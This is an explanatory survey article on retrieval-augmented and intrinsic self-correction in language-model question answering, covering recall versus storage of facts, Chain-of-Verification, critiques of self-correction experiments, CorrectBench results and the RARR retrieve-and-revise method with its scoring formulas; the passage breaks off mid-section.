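# Retrieval-augmented self-correction in closed-book question answering: when external evidence helps a model revise its answers

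## What does it mean for a model to correct an answer it gave from memory?

Retrieval-augmented self-correction is a family of techniques for making language models' factual answers more accurate. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. In these techniques, the model first answers a question from memory. A search then finds outside documents relevant to the answer, and the model uses them to decide whether to keep or change what it wrote. Some systems search after the answer is complete, and others search while the model is still writing.

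The model's first answer is the draft, and it is a closed-book answer if the model had no documents to consult when writing it. The name comes from exams. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, explain that a student in a closed-book exam has only what they remember from studying, while a student in an open-book exam may search a library. For a model, studying is training, and what it remembers is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of facts to read, so it is surprisingly hard to tell what a model has learned.

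### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A model can give a wrong closed-book answer because it never learned the fact, or because its weights hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Some models can name the club when asked about Oasis but cannot name the band when asked about the club.

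To separate failures of storage from failures of recall, the researchers tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and had it finish the sentence, or answer a question placed after the same text. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable attempts on either task were right. For recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction, and the model had to answer all four correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), the same models could not recall 25–33% of them. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

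Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as not recalled after one failure. The high storage figure is also for facts from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly favour in training, so we can't assume it applies to case law or engineering manuals. The difference between storage and recall is still clear for obscure facts. Leading models had stored obscure and popular facts at rates within a few points of each other, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

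A model can learn a fact well and still fail to recall it when the prompt changes. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests this in a controlled experiment that trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. One copy was trained on the first batch of facts only as plain statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both were then trained identically on a new batch of plain statements. They learned the new facts equally well by every measure of learning the experimenters tried, and both got nearly every new capital right when the prompt was "The capital of X is". When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy scored 0% and the second 97.7%. The first copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new facts. The models were tiny and the facts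 fictional, so the effect should not be expected to be the same size elsewhere.

The distinction matters for correction because a model may not need outside help to recover a fact that it learned but failed to recall. Sun and colleagues had models recite a relevant passage from memory before answering, and took the majority answer over twenty attempts. On one standard set of questions, Codex rose from 31.5% to 35.8% exact matches, though some of that rise probably comes from the voting. On a harder set, PaLM scored 20.5% answering directly, 23.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, also with twenty votes, and 26.5% with recitation. Merely asking a model to look at its answer again helps much less than these results might suggest. A fact that the model never learned has to come from an outside source.

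### Where the evidence comes from

Retrieval means finding passages outside the model and placing them in its input next to the question. Those passages are the evidence.

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Boardwalk" counts for far more than "famous". It handles exact names well but misses passages that make the same point in other words. Dense search uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. Dense search can connect "first gig" with "debut concert", but it may also mix up two clubs with similar histories. Web search sends the query to a commercial search engine, which covers far more text and much more recent text. Its results change from week to week, so experimenters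 who want to rerun a test often prefer a fixed collection of documents.

All of these depend on the query, which usually comes from the same model whose memory is in doubt. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch post for an independent testing firm's knowledge test, gives an example. A user asks about an "MCP query", which refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that expands the letters to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, and no search engine can correct that mistake.

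When a model revises its answer after reading evidence, only the draft is closed-book, even if the question came from a closed-book test. We therefore learn little from comparing a revised score of 70% with another model's closed-book score of 65%. A fairer comparison is with standard retrieval-augmented generation (standard RAG), in which the model reads the evidence from the start and never sees a draft.

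### Why a second answer can beat the first

Suppose a model's draft names Joy Division as the band at the Boardwalk, and after a search the model answers Oasis. The search may have caused the correction, if a passage named Oasis and the model took the name from there. But the model may instead have reread its draft and rejected Joy Division because the band had broken up before the club opened. This is a second look, and it needs no passage. The model may also have re-solved the question, which means answering again from scratch without using the draft, and happened to produce Oasis, as it would have on a fair share of fresh attempts anyway.

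A model that appears to correct an answer may instead be solving the question again. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) had Gemini Flash review and improve GPT-4o-mini's drafts on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The drafts were 33.3% correct, and the revised answers were 87.4% correct. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when given the questions without drafts, so it had solved the questions itself. With a second pair of models, the draft may have helped a little (79.3% with the real draft against 74.7% with an empty placeholder), but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

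This experiment used no retrieval, and a model that revises its own draft cannot draw on a stronger model's ability. But it does get another attempt and can usually reason for longer. Any claim that evidence corrected an answer has to account for the effects of both.

### Repairs, harms and the change in accuracy

Each question has four possible outcomes, because the draft and the final answer can each be right or wrong. A right draft can stay right or become wrong (a harm). A wrong draft can become right (a repair) or stay wrong, whether or not the model changed it to a different wrong answer.

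Accuracy before revision counts the drafts that stayed right plus the harmed ones. Accuracy afterwards counts the drafts that stayed right plus the repaired ones. Subtract the first from the second and the drafts that stayed right cancel:

change in accuracy = repair rate − harm rate

Both rates are shares of all the questions. Subtracting one from the other loses a lot of information. Suppose a model's drafts are right on 60 of 100 questions, and two hypothetical systems revise those drafts.

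| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and kept | 58 | 45 |
| Repaired | 12 | 25 |
| Harmed | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong and left | 28 | 15 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Both systems gained ten points, but System A made two correct answers wrong and System B made fifteen wrong. That difference would matter to a hospital or a law firm. System B also corrected about twice as many wrong answers. If both systems could be trained to leave correct drafts alone, System B would reach 85% and System A 72%.

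Papers often give the rates on a different base, with repairs as a share of the wrong drafts and harms as a share of the right ones. If a is the accuracy of the drafts, r the first share and h the second, the identity becomes:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

System A repairs 30% of wrong drafts and harms about 3% of right ones, while System B repairs 62.5% and harms 25%. If these shares held for a better model whose drafts are right 80% of the time, System A would still gain about three percentage points of accuracy. System B would lose 7.5 points, because the model would produce fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones that could be harmed. In practice the shares would also change, since a better model's errors are probably harder to fix, but that would hardly help System B.

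Tracking all four outcomes also shows when apparent corrections are only luck. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a certain question correctly on any attempt, and its "revision" is just a new independent attempt. The chance of a repair, (1 − p) × p, equals the chance of a harm, p × (1 − p), so accuracy does not change on average. Yet at p = 0.5, a quarter of the drafts go from wrong to right, and looking only at those cases would make the model seem to correct itself. The number of repairs therefore means little without the number of harms.

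### The question sets

Most of the experiments in this field draw on a handful of public question sets.

- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with answers from Wikipedia.
- AmbigNQ reworks Natural Questions so that a question with several possible readings has an answer for each.
- TriviaQA has questions by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents that its makers collected afterwards.
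- PopQA asks simple questions about people, places and works that range from famous to very obscure.
- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- SimpleQA, from OpenAI, has short questions with a single undisputed answer, which its makers picked for being hard for the company's own models.
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions whose reasoning steps the reader must work out, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.
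- BrowseComp-Plus pairs very hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, so that different search systems can compete on equal terms.

The form of an answer affects how easy it is to correct. StrategyQA answers are yes or no, so changing one always corrects a wrong draft or makes a right one wrong, whereas on SimpleQA a model can keep replacing one wrong name with another.

### How often leading models still guess

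Several of the strongest models of late 2026 still tend to answer questions when they don't know the answer, even though they know much more than their predecessors. The main evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall built from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. An October 2026 version dropped the questions that had become too easy.

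Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were false.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra at 50%, also at maximum effort. Google's models had far lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate was also 4% at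 medium effort, so more effort may lead to more guessing, whatever its effect on recall.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still know less than one with a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score, correct minus wrong, of 67. It got about 12 in 100 questions wrong, and its hallucination rate is near 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and four or five in 100 wrong, and it gave no answer or a partial one on most of the rest.

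A refusal is an obvious cue for a correction system to search, but a wrong answer written as fluently as the right ones is not, so the system must either check everything or find some other sign of trouble. Checking everything is risky when the drafts are this good, because the system can also change right answers to wrong ones. If it spoiled one in twenty of Fable 5.2's right answers, it would lose about four points and would have to repair four of the 21 questions the model had missed just to return to the original score.

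## Does reconsidering help when the model gets no new evidence?

In reconsideration, or intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its draft without retrieving new evidence. We need to know how this affects answers on its own before we can say what evidence adds.

### Answer, critique, rewrite

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the most common self-correction procedure, which uses three prompts. The first asks the question, and the model drafts an answer. The second shows the same model its draft and asks for a critique, with an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". The third shows it the draft and the critique and asks the question again, and the reply becomes the new answer. One round takes three model calls and two rounds take five. Some versions skip the written critique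 and ask directly for a better answer.

Reconsidering an answer might help if spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding one. But the model writes all the text in the loop, so a critique helps only if it brings out information that the first prompt did not. Asking the model to find problems may also lead it to report some when the draft had none.

### Asking the checking questions separately

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) replaced the free-form critique with specific questions. Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and others. The model writes questions to test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It then answers each question and compares the answers with the draft. Because it answers "Chicago", it leaves Clinton out of the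 final list.

The simplest version of Chain-of-Verification plans and answers the checking questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. The "factored" version answers each question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the other questions. This should matter because a language model predicts each word from everything in its input, so a draft that presents Clinton as a New Yorker makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. The checking question also goes from a person to a place, the reverse of the original question, and as the Oasis example showed, some models can recall a fact in only one direction.

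Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, without search, using 56 list questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right. When the model answered a separate question about each name, it got about 70% right. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that the model's weights often contained the fact needed to rule out a wrong name. On a harder set of lists, built from Wikipedia categories, 12% of the names in the drafts were right. Checking with the draft in view raised this to 15%, and the factored version raised it to 22%. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, possibly because a model tends to agree with whatever the question states.

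Much of the improvement on lists came from deleting names. On the birthplace questions, the best version cut the wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. The same happened with the model's biographies. The share of correct facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, but the total number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, so the number of correct facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8.

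On 418 closed-book questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, the model gave 38% of the correct answers before revising and 46% after. Deleting answers can't raise this share, so the model must have added correct ones. This is probably the best early evidence that a model can repair factual answers from memory, although the experiment didn't compare revision with a majority vote over an equal number of fresh attempts.

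Checking an answer helps less when a question has only one correct answer. The check can rule out a wrong answer, such as Joy Division, but the model still has to produce the correct one, Oasis.

### Why the early gains shrank

Optimism about the critique-and-rewrite loop in 2023 rested partly on large reported improvements from two methods, RCI and Reflexion. RCI gained about 7 points on grade-school maths problems and about 15 on commonsense questions. Both methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its draft was wrong. This is an oracle setting, which can't be reproduced by anyone who doesn't already have the answer.

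Huang and colleagues ran the self-correction loop both ways with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for up to two rounds. Their tests included 100 closed-book questions from HotpotQA.

| Accuracy (%) | Grade-school maths | Commonsense, multiple choice | HotpotQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, draft | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5, oracle setting | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without labels | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25 |
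| GPT-4, draft | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49 |
| GPT-4, oracle setting | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59 |
| GPT-4, two rounds without labels | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43 |

In the oracle setting the harm rate is zero by construction, so accuracy can only rise, and even random guessing would look like self-correction. Each commonsense question has five options, so a model that learns its first choice was wrong and guesses among the other four has a one in two chance of finding the right option within two tries. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

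Without the labels, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer, and it did so badly. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its draft about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The collapse in accuracy on the commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible, shows how easily asking a model to find problems can make it abandon a right answer. Rewording the prompt didn't help. With each of three prompts, including one stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect, GPT-4-Turbo scored slightly lower than on its first attempt, and Llama 2 lost between 4 and 40 points.

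The result on factual questions is weaker than the others. GPT-4's score on HotpotQA stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two, a difference of six questions that could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their count of repairs and harms because the set was small. The experiment does show that GPT-4's ten-point gain disappeared without the labels.

They also found two other sources of inflated gains, one of which was a weak first prompt. Self-Refine, another critique-and-rewrite method, had improved passages that were meant to include 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt had not clearly said that all of them must appear. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, the draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% after correction in the original experiment. Running the correction step on the better drafts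 lowered coverage to 75.1%.

The other was an unequal number of attempts. When copies of a model criticised one another for two rounds, they used nine responses and solved 83.0% of the maths problems. A majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

### What a fair test requires

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting results and argued that researchers had been asking several questions at once: whether a model can improve its best draft unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether its final answer is better than what other methods produce. An experiment that settles one of these questions may provide no evidence about the others.

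A fair test of self-correction must not use the correct answers at any point, including when deciding whether to stop. To show that a model corrects itself, the experimenter must also start from the best draft the model can produce, using a strong first prompt and every resource available in the correction step. To show that correction beats other methods, the experimenter must compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation, such as a majority vote. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring how often the critique finds real errors, and trying good correction prompts before reporting failure.

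Under the rule about the best draft, Kamoi and colleagues class a set-up as "unfair" if the system searches only after drafting, because the search could have informed the draft. Such an experiment can show that the final answers are good, but not that the model improved on its best attempt. The label seems a little harsh for a system that drafts from memory to avoid unnecessary searches, but the objection is a good reason to include standard RAG in the comparison.

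By these criteria, they found no major study in which a model's critique of its own work led to better answers on general tasks. They counted closed-book question answering among the failures, based on Huang and colleagues' experiment and a test of CRITIC, a search-based checking system, without its search engine. They concluded that the critique is the weak step, since models revise well when the feedback is reliable. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and they included Chain-of-Verification's list questions in that group.

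### Newer models and larger comparisons

The models in those experiments are now old, and later studies report better results for reconsideration, at least on some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares the main correction methods on the same questions and the same models, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3. On HotpotQA, the dataset closest to factual question answering, the models' first answers were right 80.8% of the time on average, and the methods changed that as follows.

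| Method | Outside tools | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no revision | No | +2.5 |
| RCI | No | −1.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | +2.3 |
| Self-Refine | No | +4.7 |
| Reflexion | No | −11.2 |
| Reflexion | Yes | +7.2 |
| RARR (searches for evidence, then edits) | Yes | +4.7 |
| RATT (checks reasoning steps against retrieved text) | Yes | −1.2 |

On average, the four correction methods without tools lowered scores by 1.3 points, and the three with tools raised them by 3.6. Reflexion appears in both groups and scored 18 points higher with tools, although Tie and colleagues note that it was designed around tools and works badly without them. Self-Refine, using only the model's memory, gained as much as RARR did with a search engine. Asking the model to reason step by step did slightly better than Chain-of-Verification. Each set had about 100 questions, so differences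 of a point or two mean little.

This column also probably doesn't measure closed-book answering. GPT-3.5 scored 82.9% here but 26% in Huang and colleagues' closed-book test. Even much more lenient marking probably wouldn't explain the whole gap, so the models may have been given passages to read.

In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues sorted answers from several models into right and wrong ones and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. RARR, which searches for evidence, corrected about as many wrong answers (51.3%) but spoiled fewer right ones (4.5%).

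Whether these shares of repairs (r) and harms (h) are good enough depends on the accuracy of the drafts (a). Rearranging the earlier identity gives the condition for a gain:

r / h > a / (1 − a)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own first answers on HotpotQA were right 88.3% of the time, so a method improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 7.5 times the share of right answers it makes wrong. That ratio is 7.8 for Chain-of-Verification, which would raise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and 11.4 for RARR, which would raise it by about two. Both gains are probably overestimates, because some of the wrong answers came from other models, and a model's own errors should be harder for it to fix.

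### Checkable tasks and factual ones

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, revise their own answers without tools or labels, and checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task. Reconsidering worked very well on Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula hold, and whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

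The closest thing to a knowledge test was 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level academic test that also requires reasoning. All five models improved there too, but the repairs and harms look very different.

| Model | Draft right (%) | Repaired (%) | Harmed (%) | Final (%) | Share of right drafts harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 63% |
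| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 27% |

A model that abandons most of its right answers is not usefully checking them. Four of the five models began below 20%, the score expected from random guessing on five-option questions, so reshuffling their answers could have raised their scores. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically significant gains in the researchers' test, and both ended near 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model with substantial relevant knowledge, gained about one point.

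Stav and colleagues also tested reconsideration on the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two other models rated how easy each task's answers are to verify, and these ratings correlated with the gain from reconsideration (0.65). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points on average. Tasks that depend on knowledge or taste did worse, with losses of 2.5 points on sports questions and 4.3 on film recommendations. Each task has only about 40 questions, so the individual losses are weak evidence, but the ordering is what one would expect if reconsidering helps only when the model has something to check its answer against.

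When prompted to revise its clue in the word game Codenames, Haiku changed it in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing short factual questions. Six mostly small models answered about 95 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in both free-answer and multiple-choice form, and revised their answers for up to five rounds. The paper reports that free answers improved quickly at first, then worsened as later rounds turned right answers into wrong ones. With the plainest prompt, however, the average free-answer score across the six models fell from 73.3% to 71.6% after one round and was 72.6% after five. Results varied widely by model, with Qwen2.5-3B dropping from 81% to 68% and a distilled DeepSeek model rising from 73% to 79%.

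Multiple-choice answers changed less often, and average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 61.9%. Rahmani and colleagues found that the models mostly kept right choices but rarely abandoned wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, models abandoned right choices freely, probably because the questions are harder and models are less likely to keep answers they guessed.

In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which church all Mexicans belong to and first named the Roman Catholic Church. On review, it wrote that most Mexicans are Catholic but not all, and it rejected the premise. The model's weights and the wording of the question contained everything needed for that correction.

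### Stored facts and missing facts

These results seem to depend on what the model can check its answer against. For a logic puzzle, the prompt contains the constraints. For a list of names, the model can check each name with an easier question. For a single obscure fact, it has only the weights that produced the draft.

If the model's weights don't hold the fact, its second answer is another guess, so revision should correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. The model can't tell which guess is better by critiquing them, because it still lacks the fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about Chain-of-Verification, warning that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

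Reconsidering can help when the model has stored the fact, because a second attempt can recall it by another route. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking often recovered facts this way. Most of the strongest models' errors on the Wikipedia facts tested there must be failures to recall stored facts, so in principle the models could fix many of them without a search engine.

The difficulty is choosing between the answers. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of stored fact right on half its attempts, and the attempts are independent. At least one of two attempts will be right 75% of the time. A model that always recognised the right answer would therefore score 75%, but one that picked at random would still score 50%. How much reconsidering helps depends on how well the model can judge its own answers, which Huang and colleagues found to be a weakness in 2023.

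Models that think before answering may also already have much of the benefit of reconsidering. Tie and colleagues found little gain for DeepSeek-V3, which they attributed to the checking it had already learned in training. Gemini Pro's small gains in the 2026 study are consistent with this, though it also had less room to improve on several tests.

Dhuliawala and colleagues' results on generating biographies offer some support for the distinction. Llama 65B with Chain-of-Verification beat PerplexityAI, a commercial system with search, on overall accuracy (71.4% against 61.6%), but PerplexityAI did better on the rarest facts. The two systems used different models, so search may not be the only reason for that advantage.

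The argument applies only to facts that the model can't infer from other things it knows. A model may know every fact needed to answer a HotpotQA question but fail to connect them the first time. A surname can also hint at a person's nationality. In such cases, thinking can produce an answer that the model never read.

A direct test would use questions about events after a model's training data ended, along with older facts that pass the storage test. The model would reconsider its drafts without labels, and its results would be compared with those from an equal number of fresh attempts. If reconsidering improved the answers about recent events by more than guessing and inference could explain, the argument about missing facts would be wrong. The argument about stored facts would be wrong if the model recalled them no more often after a second look than after the same amount of thinking before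 its first answer. None of the experiments above sorted its questions this way.

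## How does a system check a finished answer against sources and edit it?

A system can supply a fact that a model never learned by editing the model's answer, without changing the model itself. In this approach, called retrieve-and-revise, the system searches for evidence about the claims in a finished draft and edits the parts that the evidence contradicts. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known form, *RARR* (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision).

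RARR needs only the text of the draft, so it can edit the output of any model. A language model does the checking and editing. In the main experiments this was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, given a few examples in its prompt and no extra training for the task.

### From draft to edited answer

One example in the prompt is a four-sentence draft about the nose. According to the draft, the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, the switch happens about every 45 minutes during sleep, it prevents a buildup of mucus, and it is called the nasal cycle.

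RARR first turns the draft into search questions. For a draft about the nose, the questions are whether it switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions, because a single run may miss a claim. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts by hand, the questions covered everything in the draft more than 80% of the time.

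Google Search then returns five web pages for each question. RARR cuts each page into overlapping snippets by sliding a four-sentence window down it, breaking at headings. A smaller model scores each snippet for relevance to the question, and RARR keeps only the highest-scoring snippet for each question.

Next, PaLM checks whether the draft and the snippet agree by writing out the answer each implies and comparing the two. On how often the nostrils switch, the draft's answer is 45 minutes, while the snippet, from an article about a small 2016 study, gives an average of about two hours. Because the answers differ, PaLM first identifies the faulty words, "45 minutes", and then rewrites the draft with "2 hours" in their place. If the answers had matched, PaLM would have left the draft unchanged.

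Identifying the faulty words first helps keep the edit small. RARR also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. It then checks the next question against the text as edited so far, so a bad early edit carries over into later checks.

The system finishes by attaching an attribution report, a list of at most five snippets for the reader. It tries every possible set and keeps the one with the highest coverage:

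coverage = sum, over all the questions, of the best relevance score that any snippet in the set has for that question

A snippet can be highly relevant to a question without supporting the final wording. In the nose example, the draft's 45 minutes referred to sleep, while the snippet gives a general average. The edited sentence claims that the nostrils switch every two hours during sleep, which the snippet doesn't support. Gao and colleagues don't remark on this small mismatch.

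### Scoring an edit

Gao and colleagues score each edit on attribution and preservation. For attribution, human raters judge whether the report fully supports each sentence of the edited text, meaning that a reader would accept the statement "According to this source, ..." followed by the sentence. A partly supported sentence counts as zero.

attribution = fully supported sentences / all sentences

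An editor could get a perfect attribution score by deleting the draft and pasting in a retrieved document, since any document supports itself. The user would then have a well-sourced text that may not answer the question. Preservation guards against this. Raters first decide whether the edit completely preserves what the draft set out to convey, which gives an intent score of 1 or 0. A formula then measures how much of the wording survived:

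wording kept = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Here x is the draft, y is the edited text, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven steps. The nose draft has 170 characters, so the edit keeps about 96% of the wording.

preservation = intent × wording kept

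combined score = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, so it is low if either one is low. An editor that replaces the answer with an unrelated document gets 100% for attribution, 0% for preservation and 0 overall.

### What the edits achieved

The main test used three kinds of draft answer, 150 of each. PaLM wrote paragraph-length answers to Natural Questions and chains of reasoning for StrategyQA. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, replied to questions from conversations in the QReCC dataset.

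Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems. The first was EFEC (Thorne and Vlachos, *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, 2021), a much smaller model trained to correct single sentences from FEVER. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset whose makers took facts from Wikipedia and altered many of them. EFEC received the same evidence as RARR. The second was the research step in LaMDA (*LaMDA*, 2022), which writes a reply, turns it into search queries, and writes a new reply after reading the results.

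| Drafts and editor | Attribution before (%) | Attribution after (%) | Intent preserved (%) | Preservation (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Natural Questions, EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions, LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| StrategyQA, RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
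| StrategyQA, EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA, LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Conversations, RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| Conversations, EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| Conversations, LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |

EFEC had the highest attribution on all three sets, mostly because it cut the drafts down. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, said the commission was created in 2014, and wrongly said it reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. Raters gave this edit 100% for attribution and 0% for preservation. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged.

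Thorne and Vlachos had foreseen a related problem. An editor given "France is in South America" could produce "France is a republic", which the evidence supports but doesn't correct the error. They required a correction to have support and to address the mistake in the original claim. But their system was trained on single sentences, and Gao and colleagues expect it would do much better with longer training examples. LaMDA was also at a disadvantage because it was trained to chat. Given the pay commission draft, it produced a sentence beginning "I heard".

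RARR's gains are modest. More than half of the sentences in its edited Natural Questions answers still lacked full support. The combined score is also misleadingly high for an editor that changes very little. If RARR had attached its evidence and changed nothing, preservation would have been 100%, and the formula above would have given combined scores of 52.3 on Natural Questions, 39.4 on StrategyQA and 23.3 on the conversations. Editing raised those scores by about 5, 7 and 18 points. EFEC scored below its own no-edit score on Natural Questions and StrategyQA, and LaMDA scored below its own on Natural Questions and the conversations.

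The system had plenty of room to improve. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the Natural Questions drafts by hand until the sources supported everything, the edited drafts still scored 88% for preservation on the same scale. So small changes could fix most of the drafts' problems, if the editor had the right evidence.

None of these scores measures whether the edited answers were true. To test that, Gao and colleagues gave PaLM each question with the edited text, had it extract a short answer, and compared that answer with the known one. On Natural Questions, RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell for all three editors, by up to 2.6%. The test did not include PaLM rereading its draft without evidence, so we can't tell how much of the 5% came from the sources.

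### Questions that don't repeat the draft

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of RARR one at a time. To score these runs, they replaced human raters with a model that estimates whether a snippet supports a sentence, and they measured preservation by how much of the original wording remained. The figures, which are for PaLM's Natural Questions drafts, are therefore higher than those above.

| Version | Attribution before | Attribution after | Wording kept (%) | Combined score |
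|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 45.6 | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| No agreement check | 45.6 | 50.6 | 82.6 | 62.8 |
| Whole draft as the search query | 45.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
| Each sentence as a search query | 49.1 | 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 |

Without the agreement check, PaLM edits the draft after every snippet, even when the snippet doesn't contradict it. One draft stated that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a snippet saying that ballast water from ships is a major route for invasive marine species. The snippet did not mention the starfish, but PaLM still replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water". The check helped less on StrategyQA, where the combined score was 60.0 with or without it.

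Using the whole draft as the search query worked poorly because the results tended not to concern the doubtful parts. Using each sentence as a query seems to work as well as the full system, since the 0.3-point gap is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation of about 1). But the sentence-query version had two weaknesses.

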